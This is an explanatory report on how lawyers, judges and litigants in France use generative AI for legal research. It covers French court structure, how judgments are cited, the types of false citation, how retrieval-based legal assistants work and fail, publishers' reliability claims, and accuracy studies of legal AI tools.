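# Generative AI in French legal research and drafting, and its reliability in court work

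## French courts, their case law and the people who cite it

Generative AI is software that writes text in response to a request by predicting likely words. In France, lawyers, judges and people without a lawyer use it to find law and draft court documents. Some use a legal database assistant, which answers from a legal publisher's or legal technology company's own collection of law, judgments and commentary. Others use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Mistral's assistant. Any of these tools can hallucinate, which means presenting false content as fact. The best-known hallucination in legal work is a reference to a judgment that no court gave.

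The damage such a reference does depends on which court receives the document, whether a professional takes responsibility for it, how closely judges follow earlier judgments, and how easily a reader can look those judgments up.

### Two court systems

France has two separate court systems. Judicial courts hear civil and criminal cases. Administrative courts hear disputes with public bodies, such as challenges to tax bills, building permits or orders to leave the country. The division took its modern form in a law of August 1790, according to *La justice administrative en Europe*, a survey by ACA-Europe, the association of Europe's supreme administrative courts.

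France's ordinary and administrative court systems each have three levels, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *National justice systems*. Most civil cases start in the tribunal judiciaire, the general court of first instance. Employment disputes go to a conseil de prud'hommes and business disputes to a tribunal de commerce, while three other courts hear criminal cases, depending on the seriousness of the offence. Appeals go to a cour d'appel, and the highest ordinary court is the Cour de cassation. Administrative cases start in the tribunal administratif and can go to the cour administrative d'appel and then the Conseil d'État. The Tribunal des conflits decides which system should take a case when this is unclear. Half its members come from the Cour de cassation and half from the Conseil d'État.

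The Cour de cassation takes the facts as the lower court found them and decides only whether the ruling applied the law correctly. Litigants find this hard to grasp, according to the court's own guidance, which the Franco-German law centre CJFA (2019) reproduces for its students. The Conseil d'État reviews administrative rulings in the same way, but it also hears some cases from the start, such as challenges to ministers' regulations.

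### Who needs an avocat, and what a filing contains

An avocat is a lawyer admitted to a bar, who advises clients and represents them in court. Whether a party must have one depends on the court and often on the sum at stake. The rules in the table come from *La représentation devant le tribunal judiciaire*, a sheet by the Conseil national des barreaux (CNB), the national body that represents avocats; *Is the lawyer obligatory in a civil trial?*, from the government guide Service-Public; the European e-Justice Portal, for employment tribunals; and two Conseil d'État leaflets for litigants, *Introduire une requête devant le tribunal administratif* (2019) and *Introduire une requête devant la cour administrative d'appel*.

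| Court | Avocat compulsory? | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal judiciaire (civil cases) | Yes | Most claims up to €10,000; home tenancies, consumer credit, over-indebtedness; social security; some family matters, such as where a child lives |
| Conseil de prud'hommes | No | |
| Tribunal de commerce | Yes | Claims up to €10,000; insolvency proceedings |
| Cour d'appel (civil cases) | Yes | Over-indebtedness, social security, protection of adults; in employment cases a trade union representative may act instead |
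| Cour de cassation | Yes, from a small specialised bar | Election disputes |
| Tribunal administratif | Only for money claims against the State or its public establishments | Disputes over welfare, housing and unemployment support |
| Cour administrative d'appel | Yes | Certain offences against public property; cases that start in this court |

The welfare exception dates from a decree of November 2016, which the Paris public hospital group AP-HP (2017) summarised. On 23 March 2018 the Conseil d'État explained that the law requires an avocat in other cases so that litigants have a qualified person to look after their interests, and the court and the other parties have someone to deal with, as AP-HP's *Conseil d'Etat, 23 mars 2018, n° 406802* (2018) reports. Self-represented litigants, who bring or defend a case without a lawyer, are therefore mostly tenants, debtors, parents, employees or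 people in dispute with a public office, and they mostly appear in courts of first instance. Where no avocat is compulsory in the tribunal judiciaire, a spouse, a partner, a close relative or an employee of the party's business may speak for the party with written authority, according to the CNB sheet.

An administrative case begins with a filing called a *requête*. The Conseil d'État asks for a precise account of the facts, legal arguments (*moyens de droit*) showing that the decision is unlawful, and *conclusions*, which state exactly what the litigant wants the court to order. The litigant attaches the challenged decision and the supporting documents. Except in urgent proceedings, the judge cannot consider an argument that a party first raises orally at the hearing.

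A claimant can start a civil case for up to €5,000 with a written request to the court. Above that, or where an avocat is compulsory, the claimant has an official serve a summons on the opponent. According to Service-Public's *Bring a civil dispute before the court*, the request and the summons must both identify the parties and the court, state the claim and the reasons for it, describe any attempt at settlement and list the evidence. In a civil case, the word *conclusions* covers a party's arguments as well as its requests.

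None of these lists includes case law. A filing can be complete and admissible without citing any judgment, so every citation is there because someone thought it would persuade the court.

### The weight of an earlier judgment

Article 5 of the Civil Code forbids French judges to decide cases by laying down general rules. The textbook *Institutions judiciaires* explains the ban by history and the separation of powers. Before the Revolution, the *parlements*, the high courts of the monarchy, issued general regulations and saw themselves as partners in making law. A judge who issued such regulations today would be legislating. The textbook concludes that an earlier judgment never binds a judge. In English law, by contrast, a higher court's ruling binds the courts below it.

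In practice, judges, avocats and public bodies watch the two top courts closely. A cour d'appel that departs from the Cour de cassation's settled reading of a statute invites a further appeal, and the Cour de cassation can quash its ruling. Article 4 of the Civil Code also makes case law important, because it forbids judges to refuse to decide a case on the ground that the statute is silent or obscure. Judges therefore have to fill the gaps, and others rely on their rulings. The Conseil d'État leaflet gives the example of time limits for challenging an administrative decision. A person normally has two months, but that limit does not apply if the public body failed to mention it. Case law has added a further limit, not found in the code, which is generally one year from the day the person learned of the decision.

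A ruling's authority also depends on the rank of the formation that gave it. According to ACA-Europe, a panel of three judges can decide a simple case at the Conseil d'État, while the seventeen-judge Assemblée du contentieux gives the rulings with the most authority.

A false citation makes an argument look more authoritative than it is, and the higher the court it names, the stronger this effect. It also takes up the time of the opponent and the court, who have to look for the judgment. It does not decide a case by itself, because the judge may ignore it and the party who cited it may still win on the statute or the facts.

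Even genuine judgments are hard to use, and lawyers were citing them for things they do not say long before chatbots existed. The Cour de cassation guidance that CJFA reproduces concedes that readers question the court's rulings, hesitate over them and misread them. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights remarked that Conseil d'État rulings were so terse that often the reasoning was clear only from the published opinion of the official who had advised the judges. Philippe Latombe (2025), a member of parliament, quotes the remark in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi visant l'ouverture avancée des données judiciaires* and adds that the Conseil d'État has since become less terse.

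### How to identify a judgment and where to find it

A French citation gives the court, usually the chamber, the date and a case number. *Jurisprudence nationale*, on the Portail e-Justice européen, gives the full citation of a real ruling as an example: Cour de cassation, second civil chamber, 18 December 2008, no. 07-20.238. The first two digits of the case number give the year the appeal reached the court. Lower courts number their own cases, so the same number can turn up in several towns and doesn't identify a case without the name of the court.

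Rulings of the top courts also carry a European Case Law Identifier, or ECLI. It has five parts: the letters ECLI, the country, a court code, the year and a serial element. The European e-Justice Portal's *European Case Law Identifier (ECLI)* gives the example of a Conseil d'État decision of 1 March 2013, no. 355099, which becomes ECLI:FR:CESSR:2013:355099.20130301. This identifier contains the case number and date, so anyone can compare them with the rest of the citation. It also lists the Cour de cassation's criminal ruling of 27 February 2013, no. 12-81.063, which becomes ECLI:FR:CCASS:2013:CR00710. The last five digits come from an internal number, so a reader can check only the year and the chamber by eye. As of 2020, the French scheme covered the Cour de cassation, the Conseil d'État and the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews statutes, but no lower courts.

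Anyone can search four public sources free of charge:

- Légifrance, the government's legal portal, has the rulings of both top courts and a selection from the courts below.
- Judilibre, on the Cour de cassation's website, is the open-data site for all judicial courts.
- The Conseil d'État runs a matching open-data site for the administrative courts.
- ArianeWeb, the Conseil d'État's older search tool, offers its decisions together with summaries and some of the advisory opinions.

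Avocats mostly work in commercial databases such as those of Lefebvre Dalloz, LexisNexis, Lexbase and Doctrine, which add commentary and often older appeal rulings. During 2024 the main legal publishers launched generative AI assistants that draw on these collections, according to the Sénat's *L'intelligence artificielle générative et les métiers du droit*, a summary of a parliamentary inquiry. Specialised legal AI tools cost €50 to €200 per user per month at the end of that year.

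### What the public sites lack

Until recently, French courts put only a selection of their judgments online. The Law for a Digital Republic of October 2016 made free electronic publication the rule for all judgments, and an order of April 2021 set a starting date for each group of courts. Latombe gives the calendar as of February 2025.

| Courts and cases | Date in the calendar |
|---|---|
| Cour de cassation, Conseil d'État | 30 September 2021 |
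| Cours administratives d'appel | 31 March 2022 |
| Cours d'appel (civil, employment, commercial) | 30 April 2022 |
| Tribunaux administratifs | 30 June 2022 |
| Tribunaux de commerce | 31 December 2024 |
| Conseils de prud'hommes; tribunaux judiciaires (civil) | 30 September 2025 |
| Cours d'appel (criminal); courts for the gravest crimes | 31 December 2025 |
| First-instance criminal courts, intermediate offences | 31 December 2026 |
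| First-instance criminal courts, minor offences | 31 December 2027 |

The release has not kept exactly to these dates. In July 2025 a working group under Daniel Ludet, a retired Cour de cassation judge, counted about 1.3 million rulings on Judilibre: some 550,000 from the Cour de cassation, 500,000 civil rulings from the cours d'appel, 225,000 from the tribunaux judiciaires and just over 10,000 from the tribunaux de commerce. The Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025), which presents the group's findings, forecast the release of employment judgments in the near future and criminal ones at the end of 2026. It also forecast nearly two million new rulings a year once the system is complete, while Latombe expects over three million. By either estimate, Judilibre held less than one full year's expected output in mid-2025.

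Even when the publication calendar is complete, the sites will lack judgments given before each court's starting date. They will also lack judgments not given in public, for instance on certain family matters or trade secrets, and those of specialised courts such as the national asylum court. The sites mask the names of private individuals, so a reader who knows a case only by such a name cannot use it to find the judgment. The Ludet group wanted to mask the names of companies, judges, court staff and avocats too. In June 2026 the Assemblée nationale took the opposite position on judges and court staff when it adopted *Amendement n° 26* (K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues, 2026), which removed a masking clause from a criminal justice bill.

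Anyone may ask a court's registry for a copy of a judgment that is not online. The request must include the date, the case number, the parties' names and the panel that decided, which are the details a faulty citation gets wrong. The process can also be slow. The legal scholar Jérémy Jourdan-Marques, whom Latombe quotes, asked one tribunal judiciaire for four judgments in January 2020 and had received one a year later.

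How much an empty search result proves therefore depends on the court. Légifrance's *Jurisprudence*, a user manual from about 2013, states that the site has every Cour de cassation ruling since 1987, including those not selected for the court's official bulletin. If a filing cites a 2019 ruling of that court and neither Légifrance nor Judilibre has it, the ruling almost certainly does not exist. But a genuine 2012 judgment of a tribunal administratif would most likely appear on neither Légifrance, which stopped adding those judgments in 2009, nor the open-data site, which starts in 2022.

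### Three kinds of false citation

An invented citation refers to a judgment that does not exist, such as "Cour de cassation, third civil chamber, 14 April 2021, no. 20-99.991", which is made up for this report. A language model can produce invented citations in the correct form because it predicts likely words and was trained on thousands of references written this way.

A wrong reference points to a real judgment but gives the wrong date, number or court. In a hypothetical filing, the ruling of 18 December 2008 mentioned above appears as "18 December 2018, no. 07-20.238". A reader who knows that "07" marks an appeal from 2007 will notice that it is unlikely to have waited eleven years for a ruling.

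An unsupported citation gives the correct details of a judgment that does not support the party's point. In another hypothetical filing, a tenant cites the same 2008 ruling, with the correct date and number, to argue that a landlord's delay in making repairs excuses unpaid rent. The ruling concerns the effect of a party's last written submissions on appeal.

A search of a complete database exposes most invented citations. Wrong references are harder to classify, because a number that leads nowhere looks the same whether someone mistyped it or a machine made it up. Only a search by subject or wording can tell the two apart. Unsupported citations, which refer to real judgments that do not support the claim, pass every search, so someone has to read the judgment carefully. People can make all three errors without AI, so a false citation alone does not prove that its author used it.

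### The users

Avocats, judges and court staff, and self-represented litigants differ widely in their means of checking what generative AI tools produce. At the end of 2024 the Sénat found that avocats were adopting these tools quickly, while the courts had not yet given their staff any. It reported that the courts expected AI to lead few people to go without a lawyer, because specialised software is expensive and the law often makes an avocat compulsory. This argument is weak for general chatbots, which anyone can use for free, and for the many first-instance courts where people may represent themselves. For each group, evidence is needed on how often the tools produce false citations and of which kind, how many people use the tools and check the results, how judges respond to false citations, and who is responsible for the errors.

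## How legal AI tools produce an answer and where errors enter

A generative AI tool can answer a legal question from its language model alone, or it can first search a collection of documents and have the model write from the results. The difference matters when, for example, a user asks whether a French court can award more than five months' pay in damages to an employee who was dismissed without a valid reason after four full years' service.

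Since September 2017, article L. 1235-3 of the Labour Code has capped damages for unfair dismissal by length of service, and courts normally can't award more than the cap. For four years' service, it is five months' gross pay. Several employment tribunals and cours d'appel refused to apply the cap because they thought it breached an international convention on dismissal. On 11 May 2022 the Cour de cassation held that judges must apply it (no. 21-14.490) and quashed a Paris ruling of 16 March 2021 that had exceeded it. The cap does not apply if the dismissal is void, for example because the employer was punishing the employee for reporting harassment.

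### Answering from memory

A developer builds a language model by running a very large body of text through a program and adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts the next piece of text well. The finished model consists of those numbers and contains no file of judgments or list of case numbers.

A model will usually reproduce a famous ruling's date and number correctly because the ruling appears so often in its training text. The ruling of 11 May 2022 may be one such case, because employment lawyers wrote about it so much. Most judgments appear once or not at all. If the employee's avocat asks for a cour d'appel ruling on similar facts, the model still produces the text most likely to follow the request, which is a citation. Each part of the citation fits the one before it, but nothing in the process checks whether the judgment exists. The year in an invented case number will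 therefore often match the date given for the ruling, and a reader who checks only whether they match will miss the error.

The Sénat attributed the limits of generative AI's reliability in law to this reliance on probability. Chance also plays a part, because the software usually picks among several likely continuations. LexisNexis' *Manuel d'utilisation* (2025), the guide to its assistant Lexis+ AI, warns that the same request made twice may not bring the same answer. LexisNexis says this is because the assistant writes each answer afresh from the content available at that moment. Whether answers vary because of chance or because the content has changed, asking again is a poor way to check a citation.

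American models may also introduce errors by bringing Anglo-American legal ideas into French answers, according to the Conseil national des barreaux's *Grille de lecture* (2025), a review of legal AI products for avocats. Jus Mundi, an arbitration specialist in the review, acknowledged that GPT-4 most readily produced Anglo-American law. The dismissed employee might, for example, read about punitive damages, which French employment law does not have.

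### Searching before writing

Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search to this process. The software looks for relevant passages in a trusted collection outside the model's training text, then gives them to the model along with the question. The CNB notes that this costs less than retraining a model and can supply newer information. It also warns that the answer's quality depends heavily on the quality and relevance of the passages found.

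Some errors occur because a tool's collection lacks relevant sources. In September 2025, the sources behind Lexis+ AI included all rulings of the top courts and judgments from several kinds of lower court, but LexisNexis listed collective agreements, European case law and the decisions of independent public authorities as still to come. A dismissed employee's collective agreement may entitle her to a larger severance payment on top of her damages. An assistant without that agreement could give a fluent answer that omits this entitlement, with no sign that anything is missing.

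The software then splits the documents into passages, because a whole judgment or treatise covers too many points to compare usefully with one question. A bad split can separate a rule from its date or its exception. Before September 2017, article L. 1235-3 had no cap and guaranteed many employees at least six months' pay. A passage from a commentary on that version is wrong for this employee, although it was accurate at the time.

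The software then indexes the passages by turning each one into a list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. *Semantic Search API Now Live!* (Gao, 2025) explains that users of the American case-law database CourtListener can search in ordinary language and find passages that do not contain their exact words. In the French example, a search for a "limit on compensation" can find a passage about the *barème*, the usual French name for the scale of damages. The method is less good at telling opposites apart. "Judges may exceed the scale" and "judges may not exceed the scale" share a subject and almost all their words, so their vectors are likely to be close. CourtListener also offers keyword search, which is still better for finding an exact article or case number.

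### From the question to a ranked list

Many assistants rewrite the user's question before they search. According to LexisNexis, Lexis+ AI detects the purpose of the request and passes a reformulated version to the model with the passages found. A rewrite can drop the fact that decides the case. If the employee mentioned that she had complained of harassment a month before her dismissal, but the search became "damages, dismissal without valid reason, four years' service", the answer would give the five-month cap even though she may have an uncapped claim.

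Users can cause the same error by leaving the fact out. Lefebvre Dalloz's *Conditions générales du service GenIA-L* (2026), the contract for the publisher's assistant, states that the relevance of an answer depends on how complete and precise the request is. It also instructs users to keep personal data in requests to the strict minimum. An avocat therefore has to describe the facts in enough detail for the search to work, without identifying the client.

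The software then ranks the passages, mainly by how close they are to the question. A judgment can be very similar and still irrelevant. Suppose another employee with four years' service, in the same trade and town, won ten months' pay because her dismissal was void. Her case would rank high, and it would wrongly suggest that courts go above the cap in ordinary cases.

Similarity to the question also doesn't show whether a ruling still stands. The Paris ruling of March 2021 discusses the cap, an employee's losses and the reasons for awarding more, so it matches the question well. A database can record that the Cour de cassation later quashed the ruling, but that record helps only if the software uses it to remove the ruling from the list or passes it to the model with the text.

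### Writing the answer and linking the sources

The model then writes an answer from the question, the selected passages and the publisher's instructions. LexisNexis, for example, instructs the model to answer in French and only about French law. The model still writes by predicting text, so it can merge two rulings, turn a narrow holding into a general rule or add something from its training text.

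French judgments create a particular difficulty here. Recent Cour de cassation judgments set out the appellant's argument and then, under a separate heading, the court's answer. An employee's argument that the cap breaches an international convention is written as confidently as the court's reasons for rejecting it. If the software separates the argument from its heading, the model may present it as the court's view.

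The request itself can make this more likely. Lefebvre Dalloz's *Votre parcours découverte de GenIA-L Assistant* (2026) suggests asking for arguments on both sides of a problem, and its sample question is whether to reinstate a dismissed employee or compensate her. This is useful when the law is unsettled. With the cap, however, it may lead the model to give the losing argument as much space as the winning one, and a reader could conclude that the point is still undecided.

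Finally, the software attaches sources to the answer, which can produce an unsupported citation. For example, an assistant could write that judges may exceed the cap in exceptional circumstances and link to the ruling of 11 May 2022, which holds the opposite. Retrieval makes invented citations less likely, because the model can copy a reference from a retrieved passage and the software can check it against the collection. It does much less to prevent unsupported citations, which readers may trust more because the links work.

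The Lefebvre Dalloz and LexisNexis assistants generate answers from their full collections, but customers can open only the linked source texts that their subscription covers. An avocat can usually find a Cour de cassation ruling on a free public site. If the answer relies on a treatise outside the subscription, the avocat has to find another copy or leave the point out.

### A documented example: JP Intelligence

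Lexbase's help page *Optimiser vos recherches de jurisprudence avec « JP Intelligence »* explains how the publisher's case-law tool works. The user describes a situation in 50 to 300 words. The software converts the description into vectors, which Lexbase calls a fingerprint, and compares them with 7 million judgments in less than 30 seconds. That is several times the number Judilibre held in mid-2025, but Lexbase's figure covers its whole database, not only judgments from the judicial courts.

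The tool shows the three judgments with the highest similarity scores, provided they reach at least 80%. For each one, it generates a summary of the facts, a list of points in common with the user's case and a list of differences or points to watch. The user can open the passage selected as relevant or the full judgment. Finally, the tool summarises the reasons given in the three judgments and compares them with the user's facts.

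The score measures how close the two texts are, not the probability that the judgment supports the user's argument. A judgment that scores 90% may have gone against an employee in the same position. Three judgments are weak evidence of how courts usually decide. The user can display five more, but eight is still a tiny share of 7 million, and the software selects them for their similar facts.

The Cour de cassation does not re-examine the facts, so its judgments often describe them only briefly. Its May 2022 ruling settles the question about the cap, but it might score lower than a cour d'appel judgment that recounts a similar dismissal over several pages. JP Intelligence is better suited to questions such as how much courts have awarded within the cap to employees of a similar age and trade.

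Lexbase users can reduce some of these problems by filtering results by date, area of law, type of court and publication in the top courts' official collections. In this example, limiting results to those after May 2022 would remove the quashed Paris ruling. The tool also displays the legal concepts it has drawn from the description, and clicking on one limits the results to those that include it. If "void dismissal" is missing, the user can see that the search has overlooked it and rewrite the description. The list of differences is useful for the same reason, but the software generates it too, so it can omit the difference that matters most.

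### The French products

French legal technology companies began selling generative AI services in mid-2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, and at least thirty companies offered them by the end of 2024, according to the Sénat. The large publishers followed. Lefebvre Dalloz's parent group launched the assistant GenIA-L first in Spain, according to Giuffrè Francis Lefebvre's *Lefebvre Sarrut annuncia GenIA-L*. By April 2024, Lefebvre Dalloz (2024) had a login guide for French customers. LexisNexis (2023) announced Lexis+ AI in Paris on 30 October 2023, after tests with large American law firms and company lawyers, and its *Manuel d’utilisation* (2024) shows that the French version existed by June 2024.

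The CNB compared these assistants with products from Doctrine, Lamy Liaisons, Lexbase and the start-up Jimini. Its sheets date from March 2025 and rely partly on the companies' own statements. The entry on Doctrine's sources comes from *Generative AI and professional secrecy*, a guide by its competitor Jimini.

| Product | Available in France | Sources for answers | Language models, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
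| GenIA-L (Lefebvre Dalloz) | By April 2024 | The publisher's own collection | GPT-4o |
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | By June 2024 | Case law, 77 codes, 35 journals, 69 encyclopaedias, practical guides | GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Doctrine | By March 2025 | Official or proprietary documents | GPT-4o |
| Lamyline (Lamy Liaisons) | By March 2025 | The publisher's own content and official documents | GPT-4o |
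| Lexbase Intelligence, JP Intelligence (Lexbase) | By March 2025 | Statutes, judgments, journals, books | Open-source models; Mistral for part of the conversation |
| Jimini | By March 2025 | Public legal data and the law firm's own files | Proprietary and open-source models |

In 2025, four of the six products used OpenAI's GPT-4o, so those four differed mainly in their document collections, search software and instructions to the model. The models have probably changed since. LexisNexis was testing one from the French company Mistral to reduce the influence of Anglo-American law, and Lefebvre Dalloz was watching Mistral's progress because it wanted to rely less on American suppliers. The GenIA-L contract lets the publisher replace the model or its supplier at any time. A test of one version may therefore be a poor guide to the version an avocat uses a year later.

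### What the publishers claim

LexisNexis makes the strongest claim, describing Lexis+ AI in its 2023 announcement as "sans hallucination" (free of hallucination). The 2025 manual repeats the claim, explaining that the assistant takes documents only from LexisNexis content and passes them to the model with the reformulated question. This supports only the narrower claim that the assistant will seldom invent a reference. It could still cite an irrelevant judgment or misread a real one. Elsewhere in the manual, LexisNexis more plausibly describes its instructions to the model as a way to limit hallucinations. Its legal experts also check answers to a set of test questions and adjust the system.

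Lefebvre Dalloz's white paper *Vers une nouvelle ère d'IA juridique* advertised GenIA-L as the first reliable legal AI. The case for this claim rests on the collection of documents it searches. According to Lefebvre Dalloz's *Tout comprendre sur le fonctionnement de GenIA-L* (2024), 270 editors and journalists analyse 220,000 decisions and 66,000 pages of the official gazette each year. This is an advantage over the open web, because when an editor explains that the Cour de cassation has settled a point, the search can find a current passage on it.

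The same document describes GenIA-L as trained only on the publisher's collection. This cannot be true of the language model if it was GPT-4o, as the CNB reported, because OpenAI trained GPT-4o on general text. LexisNexis is more open about this, explaining that its models learned to write from web text before the company restricted them to its own content.

The July 2026 contract for GenIA-L is more cautious than the advertising. One article presents the links to sources as a guarantee of precision and reliability, but in a later one the customer accepts that answers may contain errors or approximations. Another describes the service as probabilistic and no substitute for a qualified professional's analysis. The contract also makes the customer responsible for any use of the answers.

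The other companies offer different safeguards. Lamy Liaisons keeps its chatbot off the web, so that it draws only on the publisher's content and official documents. Lexbase told the CNB that it links its results to the law in force in most cases, and its *Détails des contenus* promises fast and reliable searches in a continuously updated collection. Jimini tells avocats to reread and validate everything that generative AI produces. Its product also searches a firm's own files, which can be valuable, but it could then present an old memo, written when courts were still divided over the cap, as current advice. The safeguards in the CNB's sheet on Doctrine mostly protect confidentiality, for example through encryption and hiding customers' identities from OpenAI. These measures do not affect whether an answer is correct.

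For reliability, the CNB advises avocats to require a source for everything a tool generates, with a direct link to a trusted outside site that holds the judgment. Such a link would also help with the subscription problem, at least for judgments. The CNB also recommends trying a tool before using it on real cases and measuring its performance on legal test questions.

### General chatbots with web search

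A general chatbot with web search also retrieves documents before it writes, but from the open web, where no legal editor has selected them and paid treatises and journals are mostly out of reach. A search for the employee's question may bring up the Cour de cassation's ruling, but it may also bring up articles that law firms posted between 2019 and 2021, when tribunals were setting the cap aside, or pages in French about Belgian or Quebec law. The chatbot may also answer without searching, in which case its answer has all the weaknesses of one written from memory. Users can ask for a search and check that the answer has links.

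LexisNexis, which sells a competing product, argues that ChatGPT lacks specialised legal data and cannot guarantee the same reliability. This criticism applies best to chatbots that answer only from their training text. Newer chatbots can search several times, open the pages they find and revise a draft. Their links also usually lead to pages that anyone can read, which helps self-represented litigants.

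### Astra for Law

On 17 September 2026, OpenAI announced Astra for Law, which combines its existing GPT-6 Astra model with a legal search index and a set of instructions for legal analysis (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*). The index holds American case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions across more than 230 million web addresses. The case law comes from CourtListener and covers more than 99.9% of published American precedent, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI lance Astra for Law pour les professionnels du droit*. At launch, the index did not cover French law.

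OpenAI designed it to separate what a court decided from its other remarks and to look for material that weakens an argument, which addresses some of the errors described above. On 200 American legal questions, it passed the overall correctness check 54% of the time, compared with 38.7% for the same model with web search alone, so the specialised index and instructions helped. A French avocat who asks GPT-6 Astra a French legal question has no such index.

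OpenAI at first limited access to selected firms. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026) announced that every customer of ChatGPT Enterprise, its service for large organisations, could request it. French avocats may also encounter it in other products. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) names Legora, which already sells to French law firms, among the companies that will build on it. An avocat who uses it through another product should ask which collection supplies the French law, because the American index cannot supply it.

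## Accuracy tests of legal AI tools

An accuracy test asks a tool a fixed set of questions and grades the answers against the correct law. Researchers have run many such tests since 2024, mostly on American law. Research published up to November 2026 seems to include no independent accuracy test of the main French products, such as GenIA-L, Doctrine or the French version of Lexis+ AI. The evidence on their reliability is therefore indirect, coming from American tests of similar tools, a test in French on Luxembourg's Civil Code and a small test on French immigration law.

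### The first measurements, in 2024

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked four general-purpose models about a random sample of American federal court cases. The questions included whether a case existed, what the court had decided and how the ruling related to an earlier one. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it conflicted with the legal facts. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time, and Meta's Llama 2, the worst of the four, 88%.

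The models answered from memory. They did better on recent cases, well-known cases and cases from prominent courts. They tended to accept false assumptions in a question. Their estimates of their own certainty were unreliable, so a user learns little by asking such a model whether it is sure of a citation.

Several of the same researchers then tested tools that search a legal collection before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) wrote more than 200 questions, preregistered their plan, and put the questions to GPT-4, LexisNexis' Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They read the answers themselves and classified each as accurate, hallucinated or incomplete. An accurate answer was correct and properly sourced. A hallucinated answer contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source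 supported a point. An incomplete answer was a refusal, did not address the question or lacked proper sources.

The legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4. Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools.

A tool can have a low hallucination rate because it is accurate, or only because it seldom gives a complete answer. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated much less often than Westlaw, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. For every 100 questions, it gave fewer than 40 complete answers, and at least 17 of those were hallucinated, or more than four in ten. Westlaw's share was similar, with 33 hallucinated answers out of 75 complete ones.

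LexisNexis had promised its American customers "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Yet in a trial run before the scored questions, Lexis+ AI gave a constitutional test for abortion laws from a ruling that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. An assistant would make the same mistake in French law if it relied on the quashed Paris ruling on the cap on unfair dismissal compensation.

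Both studies concern American law, and developers have since replaced the models tested. The French Lexis+ AI also searches a different collection of documents, so the 2024 figures do not apply to it.

### Legal tools, ChatGPT and lawyers on the same questions

In October 2025, Vals AI, an American company that evaluates AI systems, published the legal research edition of its *VLAIR*, which compared AI tools with lawyers. Large American law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers. Vals put the questions to ChatGPT with web search and to three legal tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians then graded all the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

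Vals AI's *Alexi* (2025) compared AI tools with lawyers, with accuracy making up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. The AI tools scored 74% to 78% overall and the lawyers 69%. On accuracy alone, the AI tools averaged 80% and the lawyers scored 71%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the legal tools but scored six points lower on sources. For court work, that gap matters more than the equal accuracy, because the sources go into the filing. ChatGPT beat the legal tools on sources only on questions that needed the most recent information.

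An answer could lose marks for leaving something out as well as for hallucinating, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that a fifth of the answers contained hallucinations. The lawyers often lost marks for omissions because they wrote shorter answers than the graders' reference called for, but they received fewer zeros than the AI tools.

The scoring was also lenient on some risky answers. ChatGPT could not find the right documents for eight questions, but it often answered from memory anyway and received partial marks. An avocat would rather be told that the search had failed.

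Vendors have some control over what Vals publishes. Vals AI tests a product only with the vendor's consent and lets the vendor withdraw before publication. At least one of the tested companies is also a Vals customer. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were all missing from the October report. At least one major vendor took part and then declined to have its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Some of the absent companies, including Thomson Reuters and vLex, had joined an earlier Vals report in February 2025, which covered tasks such as summarising and extracting information from documents, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). If vendors withdraw mainly when they do badly, the published averages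 overstate how well the market's products perform. However, no vendor saw the questions in advance, so none could tune its product to them.

Vals included only products that customers already used for American legal research. It also did not test the tools on finding authority for an argument the user has already chosen. This task is important in litigation, and it can lead a tool to overstate what a judgment supports.

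### People working with the tools

Unlike tests of a tool's raw answers, randomised trials include the user, who may catch errors or be misled by them. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), some law students did realistic legal tasks with GPT-4 and others worked without it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

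Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, then led a trial of newer tools, *AI-Powered Lawyering*. Upper-year students completed six assignments with no AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview or with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem in steps before answering. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports that 127 students took part and that both tools substantially improved quality in four of the six assignments.

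Students using Vincent AI produced hallucinations at about the same rate as students without AI, while o1-preview added new ones, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), which summarises the journal version. vLex, the company that sold Vincent AI, claimed in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that its tool hallucinated even less than the students did, but "about the same" is the safer reading. The comparison is useful because it gives a human error rate to set beside the machine's, though the students were American and o1-preview is long out of date.

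The Conseil national des barreaux worries that avocats who rely on these tools will lose the habit of legal reasoning, and with it the ability to check the tools' output. A later Minnesota trial, described by Midwest Frontier AI, tested a similar concern on about 100 students. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that students who used AI early in an exercise did better in later stages, even after the researchers took the AI away. This is encouraging, but a single exercise cannot show the effects of years of use.

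### When no judgment fits

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found no consistent decline in hallucinated citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models used for American legal drafting. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026). The GPT-6 models have since replaced GPT-5.1, but even Astra for Law failed nearly half of OpenAI's own legal questions.

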